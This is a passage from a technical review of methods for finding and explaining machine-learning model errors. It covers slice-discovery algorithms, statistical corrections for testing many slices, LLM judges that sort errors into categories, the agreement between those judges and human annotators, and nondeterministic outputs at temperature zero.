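| ELECTRA | 51.2 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 18.1 |

Domino did no better than taking the predictions in which the model was least confident, which requires no clustering. Edisa did better on average, but some of the comparisons involve few predictions. On CoLA, a set of sentences that the model must judge as grammatical or not, 24 of the 38 BERT predictions that Edisa flagged were errors, compared with 21 of the 38 least confident predictions.

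Predicting errors is also easier than explaining them. In a second test, Hua and colleagues planted misclassified examples that shared a feature, such as negation, among randomly chosen ones. Edisa put 59% of the planted examples into its error slices, but only 19% of the examples in those slices were planted. Domino's figures were 54% and 19%. A person reading such a slice would have to spot the shared feature when about four-fifths of the examples had been chosen at random.

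The results also depend on settings that have no obvious correct value. Raising the weight of the embeddings from 0.15 to 1 on CoLA made Edisa flag one sentence instead of 38, and BERT had classified that one correctly. Two analysts with the same data could therefore get very different slices unless they record the settings and use the same ones. Hua and colleagues recommend a labelled set at least twice as large as the set to be searched for likely errors, which reduces the labour saved.

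### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work tries to make slices easier to describe, and most of it uses images. Yu and colleagues include coherence in what their algorithm maximises. It links each example to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a slice of limited size with a high total loss and many links between its members. On planted slices, 47% to 61% of the ten most typical examples belonged to the right slice, depending on the kind of weakness, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. The method needs only a loss for each example, so it also works outside classification. The researchers applied it to toxic comments as well as images.

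*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the order by describing the data before searching for weak slices. A model that handles both text and images proposes attributes, such as the background or the lighting, and tags every picture. A search then calculates accuracy for combinations of tags, so each slice has a description from the start, as in iSEA. For text, a tool like SemSlicer could supply the tags. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty attributes with three possible tags each give 32,550 slices defined by up to three tags. HiBug2 drops slices with fewer than ten pictures, but accuracy measured on ten examples can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

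Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that explanations from a separate language model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. For example, Domino's keywords for one slice of misclassified photographs of women included "man". *CB-SLICE* instead uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then derive the answer from them. Researchers can change one concept and see whether the answer changes, much as in a counterfactual edit.

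CB-SLICE usually identified known weak slices more accurately than earlier methods, but it works only for models built in this way. It also forms its groups only from errors, so an error rate can't be calculated from them. When Konforti and colleagues retested older methods on an ordinary network, HiBug2 scored below Domino on three of four datasets, though on one of them by only 0.01. The rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on the test.

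### What people conclude from a slice

A discovered slice is useful only if someone can draw a correct conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience, and the model detected objects in everyday photographs.

The researchers ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm returned four slices per object, making 40 in total. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more slices by drawing misclassified photographs at random. Participants, who did not know which method had produced a slice, looked at its top 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model did badly. They also marked the photographs that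 fitted their description and rated how hard it had been to write. Three people saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers collected up to 40 matching photographs and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the object. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, so the results cover the other 136.

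| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Both algorithms led to more correct hypotheses than random errors did, but only Domino's advantage was statistically significant. Participants also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe.

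However, the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors within a group and leave out similar photographs that the model handled well. Similarly, a slice of customer messages might contain 20 misclassified refund requests and fit the description "refund requests", even though the classifier classifies the other 300 correctly.

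People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 slices. For 45%, two of the three agreed, and for 30% all three described different groups. This resembles the disagreement over BiDAF's error categories, except that those categories had vague written definitions and these slices had none.

The result for any single hypothesis is uncertain. If the true accuracy is around 60%, a gap measured with 40 matching photographs and 100 typical ones has a margin of error of about 18 points. In a small trial with five hypotheses, switching from the usual method of searching for photographs to another lowered the model's accuracy on matching photographs from 47% to 30%, though the study's main conclusions held with both methods. Clinicians or content moderators who know their data well might also interpret slices better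 than these students did.

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools show users counter-evidence, meaning examples that fit the hypothesis but that the model got right. An analyst can find them by writing the hypothesis as a query.

### How large a slice has to be

Even a well-described slice may look weak only because of which examples happened to be in the evaluation set. For a slice chosen in advance, an interval shows how much this could matter. Let a be the accuracy on the n examples in the slice, b the accuracy on the m examples outside it, and s the slice's share of the whole. The 95% interval for the gap between overall and slice accuracy is approximately

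gap ± 1.96 × (1 − s) × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

The factor (1 − s) is needed because the slice is part of the whole it is compared with. Suppose the company's classifier is 84% accurate on 1,000 messages, but 74% accurate on the 100 that mention a gift card and 85.1% on the other 900. The gap between the slice and the whole is 10 points with a margin of 8.0, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 18 points. If only 50 messages mentioned a gift card, the same 10-point gap would have a margin of 11.8, and there might be no true gap. For very small slices, or accuracies near 100%, the formula is unreliable and an exact binomial method is better.

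The analyst can also work out beforehand how many examples a slice needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level, the number is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × a(1 − a) / gap²

when the slice is a small part of the data. For a slice at 74% and an overall accuracy of 84%, that gives 7.84 × 0.1924 / 0.01, or about 150 examples.

Many slices in published work are much smaller. With 50 examples, the chance of detecting this 10-point gap is only about 36%. The measured gap would also have to exceed 12 points to be significant, so every analyst who detected the weakness would overstate its size.

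### Many tests and the worst slice

The 5% level means that a slice with nothing wrong has a 5% chance of looking significantly different. If an analyst tests 172 slices, as happened in the Robustness Gym session, and the model has no weak slices at all, the expected number of false alarms is

172 × 0.05 = 8.6

This holds even if the slices overlap. Finding 12 significant slices among 172 would therefore be only weak evidence that any of them is real. The same applies to explanations. In their analysis of real errors, Hua and colleagues tested each error slice for 38 linguistic features at the 5% level. Twenty slices would require 760 tests, and chance alone could produce as many as 38 significant results.

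Picking the worst of many slices also tends to exaggerate its weakness. If 172 separate slices of 50 messages each all had a true accuracy of 84%, the classifier would misread 8 messages per slice on average. In the worst slice, it would typically misread 15 or 16 by chance, for an accuracy of about 69%. An analyst who reported that slice would report a 15-point weakness that did not exist. On 50 new messages of the same kind, accuracy would on average return to 84%.

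Larger slices reduce the exaggeration but do not remove it. With 500 messages in each slice, the worst would still score between 79% and 80%. A truly weak slice will also look worse than it is if the analyst chose it for its low score.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 172 tests, a slice would need a p-value below 0.05 / 172, or 0.00029. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it requires much larger slices. The table assumes an overall accuracy of 84% and an 80% chance of detection.

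| True gap | Examples needed for one slice chosen in advance | Examples needed when testing 172 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 520 | 1,320 |
| 10 points | 151 | 383 |
| 20 points | 45 | 115 |

### Effect sizes and false discoveries in Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed a search that addresses these concerns. Their program, Slice Finder, works on tables of data, where a slice is a combination of values such as "country is Germany and sex is male". It tests single conditions first and adds another only if the simpler slice did not qualify.

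A slice has to pass two tests. Welch's t-test checks whether the average loss is higher inside the slice than outside it by more than chance would explain. The slice must also have a large enough effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

The effect size expresses the gap in units of the typical spread between examples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Testing effect size as well as statistical significance is useful because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a very large dataset.

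Chung and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, yet the effect size was larger for men (0.28 against 0.18) because each slice is compared with everyone outside it. For men, that group is women, whose average loss was only 0.22. For people in professional occupations, the group includes many men, so its average loss was higher, at about 0.33.

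The choice of threshold matters as much as it does for ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the 10-point gap for gift cards has an effect size of 0.28. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in some experiments, which would have excluded the gift card slice. The company might still care about it if those messages are valuable.

To deal with the number of tests, Slice Finder limits the share of reported slices that are false, instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. If V is the number of false discoveries and R the number of all discoveries, it aims for

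expected V / expected R ≤ α

The method, called α-investing, treats the significance level as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on every test, so an early test that finds no significant result leaves little or nothing for later ones. It therefore begins with the large slices that are most likely to be weak.

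This method works without knowing in advance how many slices the program will test, which is an advantage over the better-known Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than α times its rank divided by the number of tests. All slices up to that rank count as discoveries. With 172 tests and α at 0.05, the 12 slices with the lowest p-values would all count if the twelfth-lowest p-value were at most 0.0035, whereas Bonferroni would require each of them to be below 0.00029.

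### Searching on one half and confirming on the other

All these corrections depend on a complete count of the tests, including the rules that the analyst tried by hand and forgot. They also don't suit SEAL or Domino, which use the errors to form the groups, so a p-value calculated on the same data would be meaningless even after correction.

A simpler remedy works with any search method. The analyst first splits the labelled messages at random, searches one half as freely as they like, and writes down the few slices that seem worth reporting. They then measure only those slices on the other half. If they test 12 slices and none is really weak, they can expect 0.6 false confirmations at the 5% level instead of 8.6. If even that is too many, they can apply a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, which reduces statistical power much less than correcting for 172. The accuracy figures from the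 second half also avoid the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst slices, provided the analyst reports all 12 and not just those that passed. Tai and Li followed the same logic when they checked their revised codebook on held-out documents.

The description must determine which messages in the second half belong to the slice, without reference to whether the classifier was right. This is easy for a rule such as "contains 'gift card'". For a label such as "sarcastic complaints", a person or a language model has to select the messages without seeing the predictions. Domino's own groups are unsuitable here because the algorithm uses the predictions to assign examples to groups, so it would collect the errors again.

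The halves must also not overlap in content, so if one customer sent the same complaint five times, all five copies should go into the same half. Like any held-out set, the second half stops being a fair test once the analyst sees its results and adjusts a rule.

The main drawback is the smaller sample. If 100 of the company's 1,000 messages mention a gift card, about 50 will be in the second half. A one-sided test, which looks only for lower accuracy, would detect a true 10-point gap about half the time. A failed confirmation on so few messages is therefore poor evidence that the classifier is fine.

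The company can get around this because it receives new mail every day. It can run the gift-card rule on unlabelled messages and pay people to label 150 of the matches, plus a random sample of other messages for comparison. This tests the suspected weakness properly and costs a small fraction of what it would to label a second full evaluation set, in which only one message in ten would mention a gift card.

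## Language models that name the causes of errors

Slice discovery looks for kinds of input that a model gets wrong. When a model writes out a long answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, the answer itself also contains evidence of what went wrong. Reading thousands of such answers by hand is slow, so researchers now often use an LLM judge, a large language model that they prompt to grade or categorise another model's outputs. The usual pipeline has four steps:

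1. The judge reads a failed answer next to the question and the reference answer.
2. It writes a short description of the cause.
3. A language model merges the descriptions into a list of categories, called a taxonomy.
4. The model assigns each error to a category.

The output is a set of percentages for comparing models, such as "15% of the errors are omissions". These percentages measure something about the models only if another competent judge would get roughly the same ones.

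### The stages of ErrorMap

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) present a general version of this pipeline. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy they built by applying it to 83 models and 35 datasets, including exam questions, medical texts, tables and programming tasks. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

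In the first stage, the judge receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, notes whether the wrong answer meets each requirement, and quotes the relevant words. It then gives a short title to the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from that one.

For example, GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. Its answer identified Tasmar as a brand name for tolcapone and described its use in Parkinson's disease. The judge marked the active ingredient as correct but all the inactive ingredients as missing, and titled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

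In the second stage, the model reads a batch of titles with their frequencies and proposes categories, each with a description. It revises the list as it reads more batches, reviews the final version, and assigns every title to the single category that fits best. It can then divide each category in the same way. This stage uses only the titles and their frequencies, so a detail missing from a title cannot affect its category.

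### The categories in ErrorAtlas

ErrorAtlas has 17 main categories. The table shows the six most common.

| Category | Share of errors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.6% | Leaving out content that the task asks for |
| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% | Misunderstanding the task or the kind of output it needs |
| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.1% | Drawing a wrong inference |
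| Incorrect Identification | 9.0% | Mistaking one object, concept or attribute for another |
| Computation Error | 8.5% | Wrong numerical, algebraic or geometric results |
| Output Formatting Error | 7.7% | Breaking rules on structure, markup or punctuation |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that omissions and misread tasks are common but that researchers have given them little attention. They also found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning than the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash, a detail that a score alone would not have shown.

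Another reported finding, that about 44% of the errors on three reasoning benchmarks had little to do with reasoning, depends heavily on how the error categories are defined. Half of those errors (22% of the total) were classed as Computation Error, but that category's description includes "faulty derivations", which many people would call bad reasoning.

### Checking one model with another

Most of the validation relied on a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepted 91% of the judge's explanations. To test the categories, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave it errors, each with the assigned category and a random one, and it chose the assigned category 92% of the time.

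The second test is easy to pass because a random alternative is usually clearly wrong. For the Tasmar answer, the choice might be between Missing Required Element and Unit Conversion Error. Specification Misinterpretation would be a harder alternative, since GPT-4o may have read the question as a request for general information about the drug.

In a third, more demanding check, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt and compared 100 of the new titles with the originals by hand. Although the wrong answers were the same, the new title named a different error in 25 cases. In the other 75, the two titles overlapped or differed only in how specific they were.

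The list of categories was more stable. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, the new list recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, it recovered only 52%, though these included most of the common ones. But individual errors can still change category when the list is stable, and these checks did not measure how often independent human annotators would agree with the judge's choice of category.

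### Majority votes over repeated runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the judge several times. The paper evaluates agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight. Each task has subgoals written as plain sentences, for example "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 judges from the record of the agent's work whether the agent achieved each subgoal, and the majority verdict across the runs determines the score.

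The method votes on the cause of an error only when its runs differ on whether the agent succeeded. It then derives an error type from each explanation and chooses the most common. If every run finds that the agent missed a subgoal, the method turns the first run's explanation into a short error type and ignores the others, so it does not check whether the explanations give the same cause. A final prompt merges similar types.

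Chong and colleagues also had the agent attempt each airline task 20 times and found that it could fail the same task in different ways. In one attempt at a task, the agent did not check the customer's ticket type and so failed to cancel the old flight. In another attempt at the same task, it invented a price of $2,613, which stopped it from making the booking and led to three further errors. Counting error types would record several failures for the second attempt, although the invented price caused the rest.

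The judge's kappa with human raters on whether the agent had achieved a subgoal ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across eight small samples. For error types, Chong and colleagues report only that people disagreed with the method on 6% to 23% of subgoals. These percentages may make the method look better than it is, because they apparently include subgoals that the agent achieved, for which there was no error to name.

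### One error, two categories

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined whether such categories are measurements at all. The study began as an analysis of how language models fail at maths. Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records and 1,546 failures. The problems were variations on only eight basic structures.

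The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of three kinds of failure:

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the solution.
- **Format Instability:** the output breaks a required structure.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, covered failures with no evidence for any of the others. Because the judge could find evidence for several categories in one answer, a program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

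An invented problem illustrates the effect of the order. A plumber charges £40 an hour for the first two hours and £30 an hour after that. Three models give the wrong cost for a five-hour job, which should be £170.

| Model's working | Evidence for | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the lower rate, then calculates 5 × 40 = 200 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
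| Calculates 2 × 40 = 80, mentions the lower rate, then adds 3 × 40 and gets 200 | Collapse and Drift | Collapse | Drift |
| Calculates 2 × 40 = 80, then 3 × 30 = 60, and gets 140 | Drift | Drift | Drift |

Collapse accounts for two of the three errors if the program tests it first, but only one if the program tests Drift first, even though the models' answers and the judge's evidence are the same.

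In the real data, 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these combined Collapse with Drift. The definitions make this overlap likely, since noticing a detail is a correct early step and dropping it is a later error. When Beesetty checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

Mismodeling includes only the failures left over from the other three categories, so its position doesn't matter, and the other three can be ordered in six ways. Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six orders. The higher figure counts every failure with any evidence for Collapse, and the lower one counts only those with no evidence for the other two. Collapse was the largest category in three of the orders, and Drift was the largest in the other three.

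The overlap was greatest in the weakest models, but it was still 38.7% among the eight that solved at least a tenth of the problems. Collapse stayed ahead in both of the first two orders only for Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Only 10.9% of that model's failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with at least 30.5% for every other model. Its errors may have been clearer, or the judge may have treated its own answers differently.

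ErrorMap has no fixed order of tests, but it also forces a choice by limiting the analysis to the first major error and one category per error. In one of its examples, a model had to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The model found all three arrangements of 10, 10 and 1, but put only one in its final answer. It also never checked whether 9 could be the largest number. This failure could count as a missing element, an enumeration error or incomplete reasoning. An analyst could estimate how much such choices matter by reordering the categories in the prompt and counting how many labels change.

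### Native speakers against the judge

To check the labels, Beesetty asked native speakers of all eleven languages, one per language, to read 179 of the answers. They first judged whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified an important detail but later ignored or misapplied it. They saw neither the judge's verdict nor the category name.

The speakers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether each answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. The table shows how they answered the second question for the 142 answers that the speakers considered wrong.

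| | Speaker: Collapse | Speaker: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, or 50.7%, when chance alone would produce 45.7%. Kappa was therefore only 0.093.

This could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or the judge applies it differently from people. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the first set of labels. The second group marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of speakers had a kappa of 0.659, but neither group's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, at least with the definition and example both groups received.

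A second LLM judge would have been a poor substitute for the second group of people. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with Claude Sonnet 5 on these answers (kappa 0.333) than with the speakers (kappa at most 0.090). Qwen2.5-32b erred in the other direction, labelling only 13.2% of the answers as Collapse, while the speakers chose that label for about 40%.

### The same judge with the human instructions

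Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the speakers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers with only definite labels, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the agreement between the two groups. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

The original prompt had differed from the speakers' instructions in four ways:

- It also counted parts of a problem that the model had invented, as well as parts it had noticed.
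- It told the judge to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every answer, which may encourage a judge to find some.
- It gave no example.
- It told the judge to compare the answer with the reference.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. But the experiment shows that the prompt can cause a low kappa between a judge and a person, even when the model can make the distinction.

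### A missing clause about puppies

The judge labelled 66.2% of the wrong answers as Collapse, while the first group of speakers labelled 36.6% that way, a ratio of 1.81. Most of this excess came from one round of two closely related problems, where the ratio was 4.18. Outside that round, the ratio was 1.17.

In these two problems, Ibrahim has dogs with "13 puppies with spots" each, and the model has to calculate what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The words "with spots" are missing from the Bengali and Chinese translations. The reference answer is 89% (801 of 900 puppies), but the correct answer to the faulty translations is 11% (99 of 900). All twelve models scored zero on the problems in these two languages, often because they had solved the faulty translation correctly.

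The judge chose Collapse for 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample, while the two groups of speakers chose it for 4 and 8. One speaker remarked, without being asked about the translation, that the text did not mention spots on Ibrahim's puppies. The question was defective, but the judge had attributed the error to the models' reasoning.

Without this round, the kappa between the judge and the first group of speakers was still only 0.180. The faulty translations explain much of the difference in how often the judge and the speakers chose Collapse, but little of their disagreement about individual answers.

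### Beesetty's four checks

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category instead. This requires only another pass over the existing verdicts.
2. Report how often an error fits more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample from six languages, mostly ones in which the models did well, had shown almost no difference between the judge's and the speakers' rates of Collapse.
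4. If the judge chooses a category much more or less often than people do, read the examples responsible before reporting the difference as a bias.

Beesetty particularly recommends a second group of annotators for the third check. With only one group, the low kappa would have looked like a fault in the category.

The study covers one type of maths problem and one category that Beesetty defined. Only one speaker per language took part in each round, and the Telugu speaker was Beesetty. Two judges can disagree about many answers and still rank the models in the same order, so poor agreement on individual errors does not prove that comparisons between models are wrong. The sample was too small to test whether the rankings agreed.

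### Agreement in other studies

Other studies from 2026 report better agreement. In *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled the mistakes that small models made on maths problems, with up to five failure modes per wrong answer. Two other language models relabelled 300 of these answers, and people labelled 100.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, built taxonomies for agents from records of the agents' own runs. They compared a panel of four language models with expert labels on 117 runs from the TRAIL benchmark. The table lists the figures from both studies alongside those from Beesetty and from Chong and colleagues.

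| Study | Task | Categories | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Is the answer correct? | 2 | Judge and speakers | 0.932 |
| | Did the model notice a detail and drop it? | 2 | Judge with original prompt and first speakers | 0.093 |
| | | 2 | First and second speakers | 0.659 |
| | | 2 | Judge with human instructions and second speakers | 0.636 |
| Chong and colleagues | Did the agent achieve the subgoal? | 2 | Judge and people | 0.60–0.94 |
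| Wu, He and colleagues | Failure modes in maths | Probably 20 | Pairs of language models | 0.73–0.77 |
| | | Probably 20 | Language model and people | 0.74 |
| | | Probably 20 | People | 0.80 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Area of an agent's failure | A few broad areas | Panel of models and experts | 0.52–0.73 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the errors differ in difficulty and kappa depends on how common each category is. The lowest value belongs to a yes-or-no question, so the number of categories does not explain the spread. Agreement depends more on whether raters can check the answer against something. They can use a reference answer to tell whether 89% is correct, but they have to interpret the working to decide whether the model noticed a detail and then dropped it.

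Broad categories probably raise agreement. In Cemri and colleagues' figures, two labels count as agreeing if they fall in the same general area, even if they are for different failures within it. Agreement also depends on which categories are used. With the same panel and prompts, kappa was 0.516 with TRAIL's own 20 categories and 0.682 with the new taxonomy. Better prompts and a round of discussion raised it to 0.725.

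Shared instructions have the clearest effect, as Beesetty's experiment with the judge shows. They also limit what we can conclude from a high kappa. Both groups of speakers read the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and leaves it out of the final step. A team given a different example might classify errors differently and agree among themselves just as well.

Judges from one model family may agree because they share tendencies. In *CritICL*, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.77 with GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, and 0.73 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 300 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. Cemri and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing their mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4. Agreement with the experts fell from 0.682 to 0.625, which suggests that a varied panel matches human judgment better, though this is only one comparison.

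### From an agreed label to a cause

Even perfect agreement on a label would not show that the label is the correct cause. Two readers may agree that a model mentioned the plumber's lower rate and then ignored it, but this describes only the written working. The model may have arrived at £200 in a way the working does not show. Cemri and colleagues accept a taxonomy only after four language models can apply it with a mean kappa of 0.75, but they note that this shows consistency and not correctness.

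The same faults can also appear in successful answers. Cemri and colleagues applied one of their taxonomies to 85 runs on tasks that an agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The median number of kinds of failure was four in failed runs and three in successful ones, so many of the faults that a judge finds in a failed run may be harmless. ErrorMap can't make this comparison because it analyses only failures. An analyst could make it by giving the judge a mixture of right and wrong answers without saying which are which.

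A judge's instructions can cause false alarms. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a run had succeeded. When the models first had to check the run against every failure in the taxonomy, their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 points because they predicted failure too often. This supports Beesetty's suspicion about prompts that tell a judge to look for every kind of failure.

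The labels seem to reflect some real differences between the models. In *CritICL*, the ranking of failure modes was very similar for small and large models of the same family, with rank correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. Between families, the correlations were below 0.5. If the labels reflected only GPT-4o-mini's tendencies as a judge, the two families should have looked more alike. The labels were also useful for choosing examples for a larger model's prompt. On one maths benchmark, the model scored 53.1% with explained mistakes chosen at random and 59.2% with mistakes chosen by failure mode.

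Improvements of this kind are only indirect evidence about causes. On 50 programming tasks, Cemri and colleagues had an agent review its own work in different ways. It solved 25 tasks without a review, 30 with a free-form review, 34 with a fixed list of general failures and 35 with the taxonomy made from its own runs. Having a list evidently helped, but the agent solved only one more task with the taxonomy than with the general list. Chong and colleagues replaced the generic errors in an existing prompting method with the ones their judge had found. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini gained five points with either set of errors, but the judge's errors worked better on a set of hard airline tasks.

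A more direct test is to change the suspected cause, as with a counterfactual edit. For the plumber problem, an analyst could add the reminder "The lower rate applies from the third hour" and, in a separate run as a control, an equally long reminder about something else. If only the first reminder corrects the answer, the error probably came from how the model handled the lower rate.

Xia instead has the model answer the same question with different evidence: no passages, the full text, passages chosen by a search system, and only the passages that contain the answer. If the model succeeds with the relevant passages alone but fails with the full text, it can use the evidence but has trouble finding it. Xia cautions that this shows how the model behaves under different conditions but does not identify the computation behind a particular answer.

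Faulty questions need a similar test. For *RoadmapBench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents at three ability levels attempt each programming task before publishing the benchmark. They sorted the failures into task defects and agent limitations, repaired the defects, and checked the tasks again. The equivalent for the puppy problems would be to restore "with spots" to the Bengali and Chinese texts and run the models again. The other seven translations in that round kept those words, and none of those languages had a score of zero, which already gives a good idea of the result.

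## Running a diagnosis again: versions, records and tools that stop working

Suppose a colleague at the customer-message company wants to check the diagnosis that the classifier is weak on complaints containing "thanks". The original analyst counted 30 errors in 40 such complaints. The colleague could do one of three things:

1. Rerun the analysis on the same outputs. The colleague applies the query to the stored predictions and should get exactly 30 of 40. Any other figure means that the query, the count or one of the files is wrong.
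2. Repeat it on fresh data. The same classifier labels new complaints, and the error rate should match the old one within sampling error.
3. Apply it to a new model. A different classifier labels the same 40 complaints, and the colleague finds out whether the weakness is still there.

Each aim requires the colleague to keep different things fixed.

| | Same outputs | Fresh data | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
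| Messages and reference labels | The same file | New messages, with the same rules for collecting and labelling | The same file |
| Predictions | The stored ones | New ones from the old model | New ones, plus the stored ones for comparison |
| Query, taggers and exclusions | The same | The same | The same |
| Model weights or dated service version | Not needed | The same | Different, with the version on record |
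| Prompt and sampling settings | Not needed | The same | The same, or different with a note of the change |
| Random seeds | Only for analyses that draw samples | Also any seed for the model's answers | Also the training seed, since training runs can differ on a slice |

The first kind of rerun is the easiest, and it works even if the model no longer exists. Stored predictions also make the third kind more informative. Suppose a new classifier misreads 22 of the 40 complaints instead of 30. If the colleague has only the two error rates, 75% and 55%, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points and could be due to chance. With the predictions for each message, the colleague might see that the new classifier corrected nine errors and made one new one. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

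Some queries select different questions when the model changes. The distractor query for BiDAF, for example, includes a condition on BiDAF's answer, which changes when another model is used. To test a new model on the 192 questions that BiDAF got wrong, an analyst needs a list of those questions.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Repeating an analysis with the same language model can be difficult because the model may not give the same answer twice. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing one. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

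Running the same model on the same input often doesn't give the same output, because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order and change the output.

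*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model's calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control whose requests share a batch with theirs. Setting a random seed doesn't help, because it fixes only the random choice of tokens. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers varying server load the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers.

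Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects the predictions of a small Qwen model. They ran the same texts twice one at a time and then once in batches of 32, and compared the model's top-ranked next token at 32,640 positions. The two one-at-a-time runs matched at every position. Batching changed the token at 62 positions (0.19%), and in every case the two leading candidates had been nearly tied.

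Such small rates add up in long answers. If each token had a 0.19% chance of changing, independently of the others, a one-token label would change about once in 530 messages, but 32% of 200-token answers would change somewhere. After the first change, the rest of the answer can also differ. In a test on maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one token between single and batched runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to prefer its first choice more clearly, which reduced the figure to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.9 points.

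The effect on scores can be small. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) reports that when several models were run five times at temperature zero, accuracy and macro F1 had a standard deviation of at most 0.008. But individual answers can change even when the score is stable. If 20 of the company's messages change from right to wrong and 20 others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, while the count for a slice of 40 complaints may shift noticeably.

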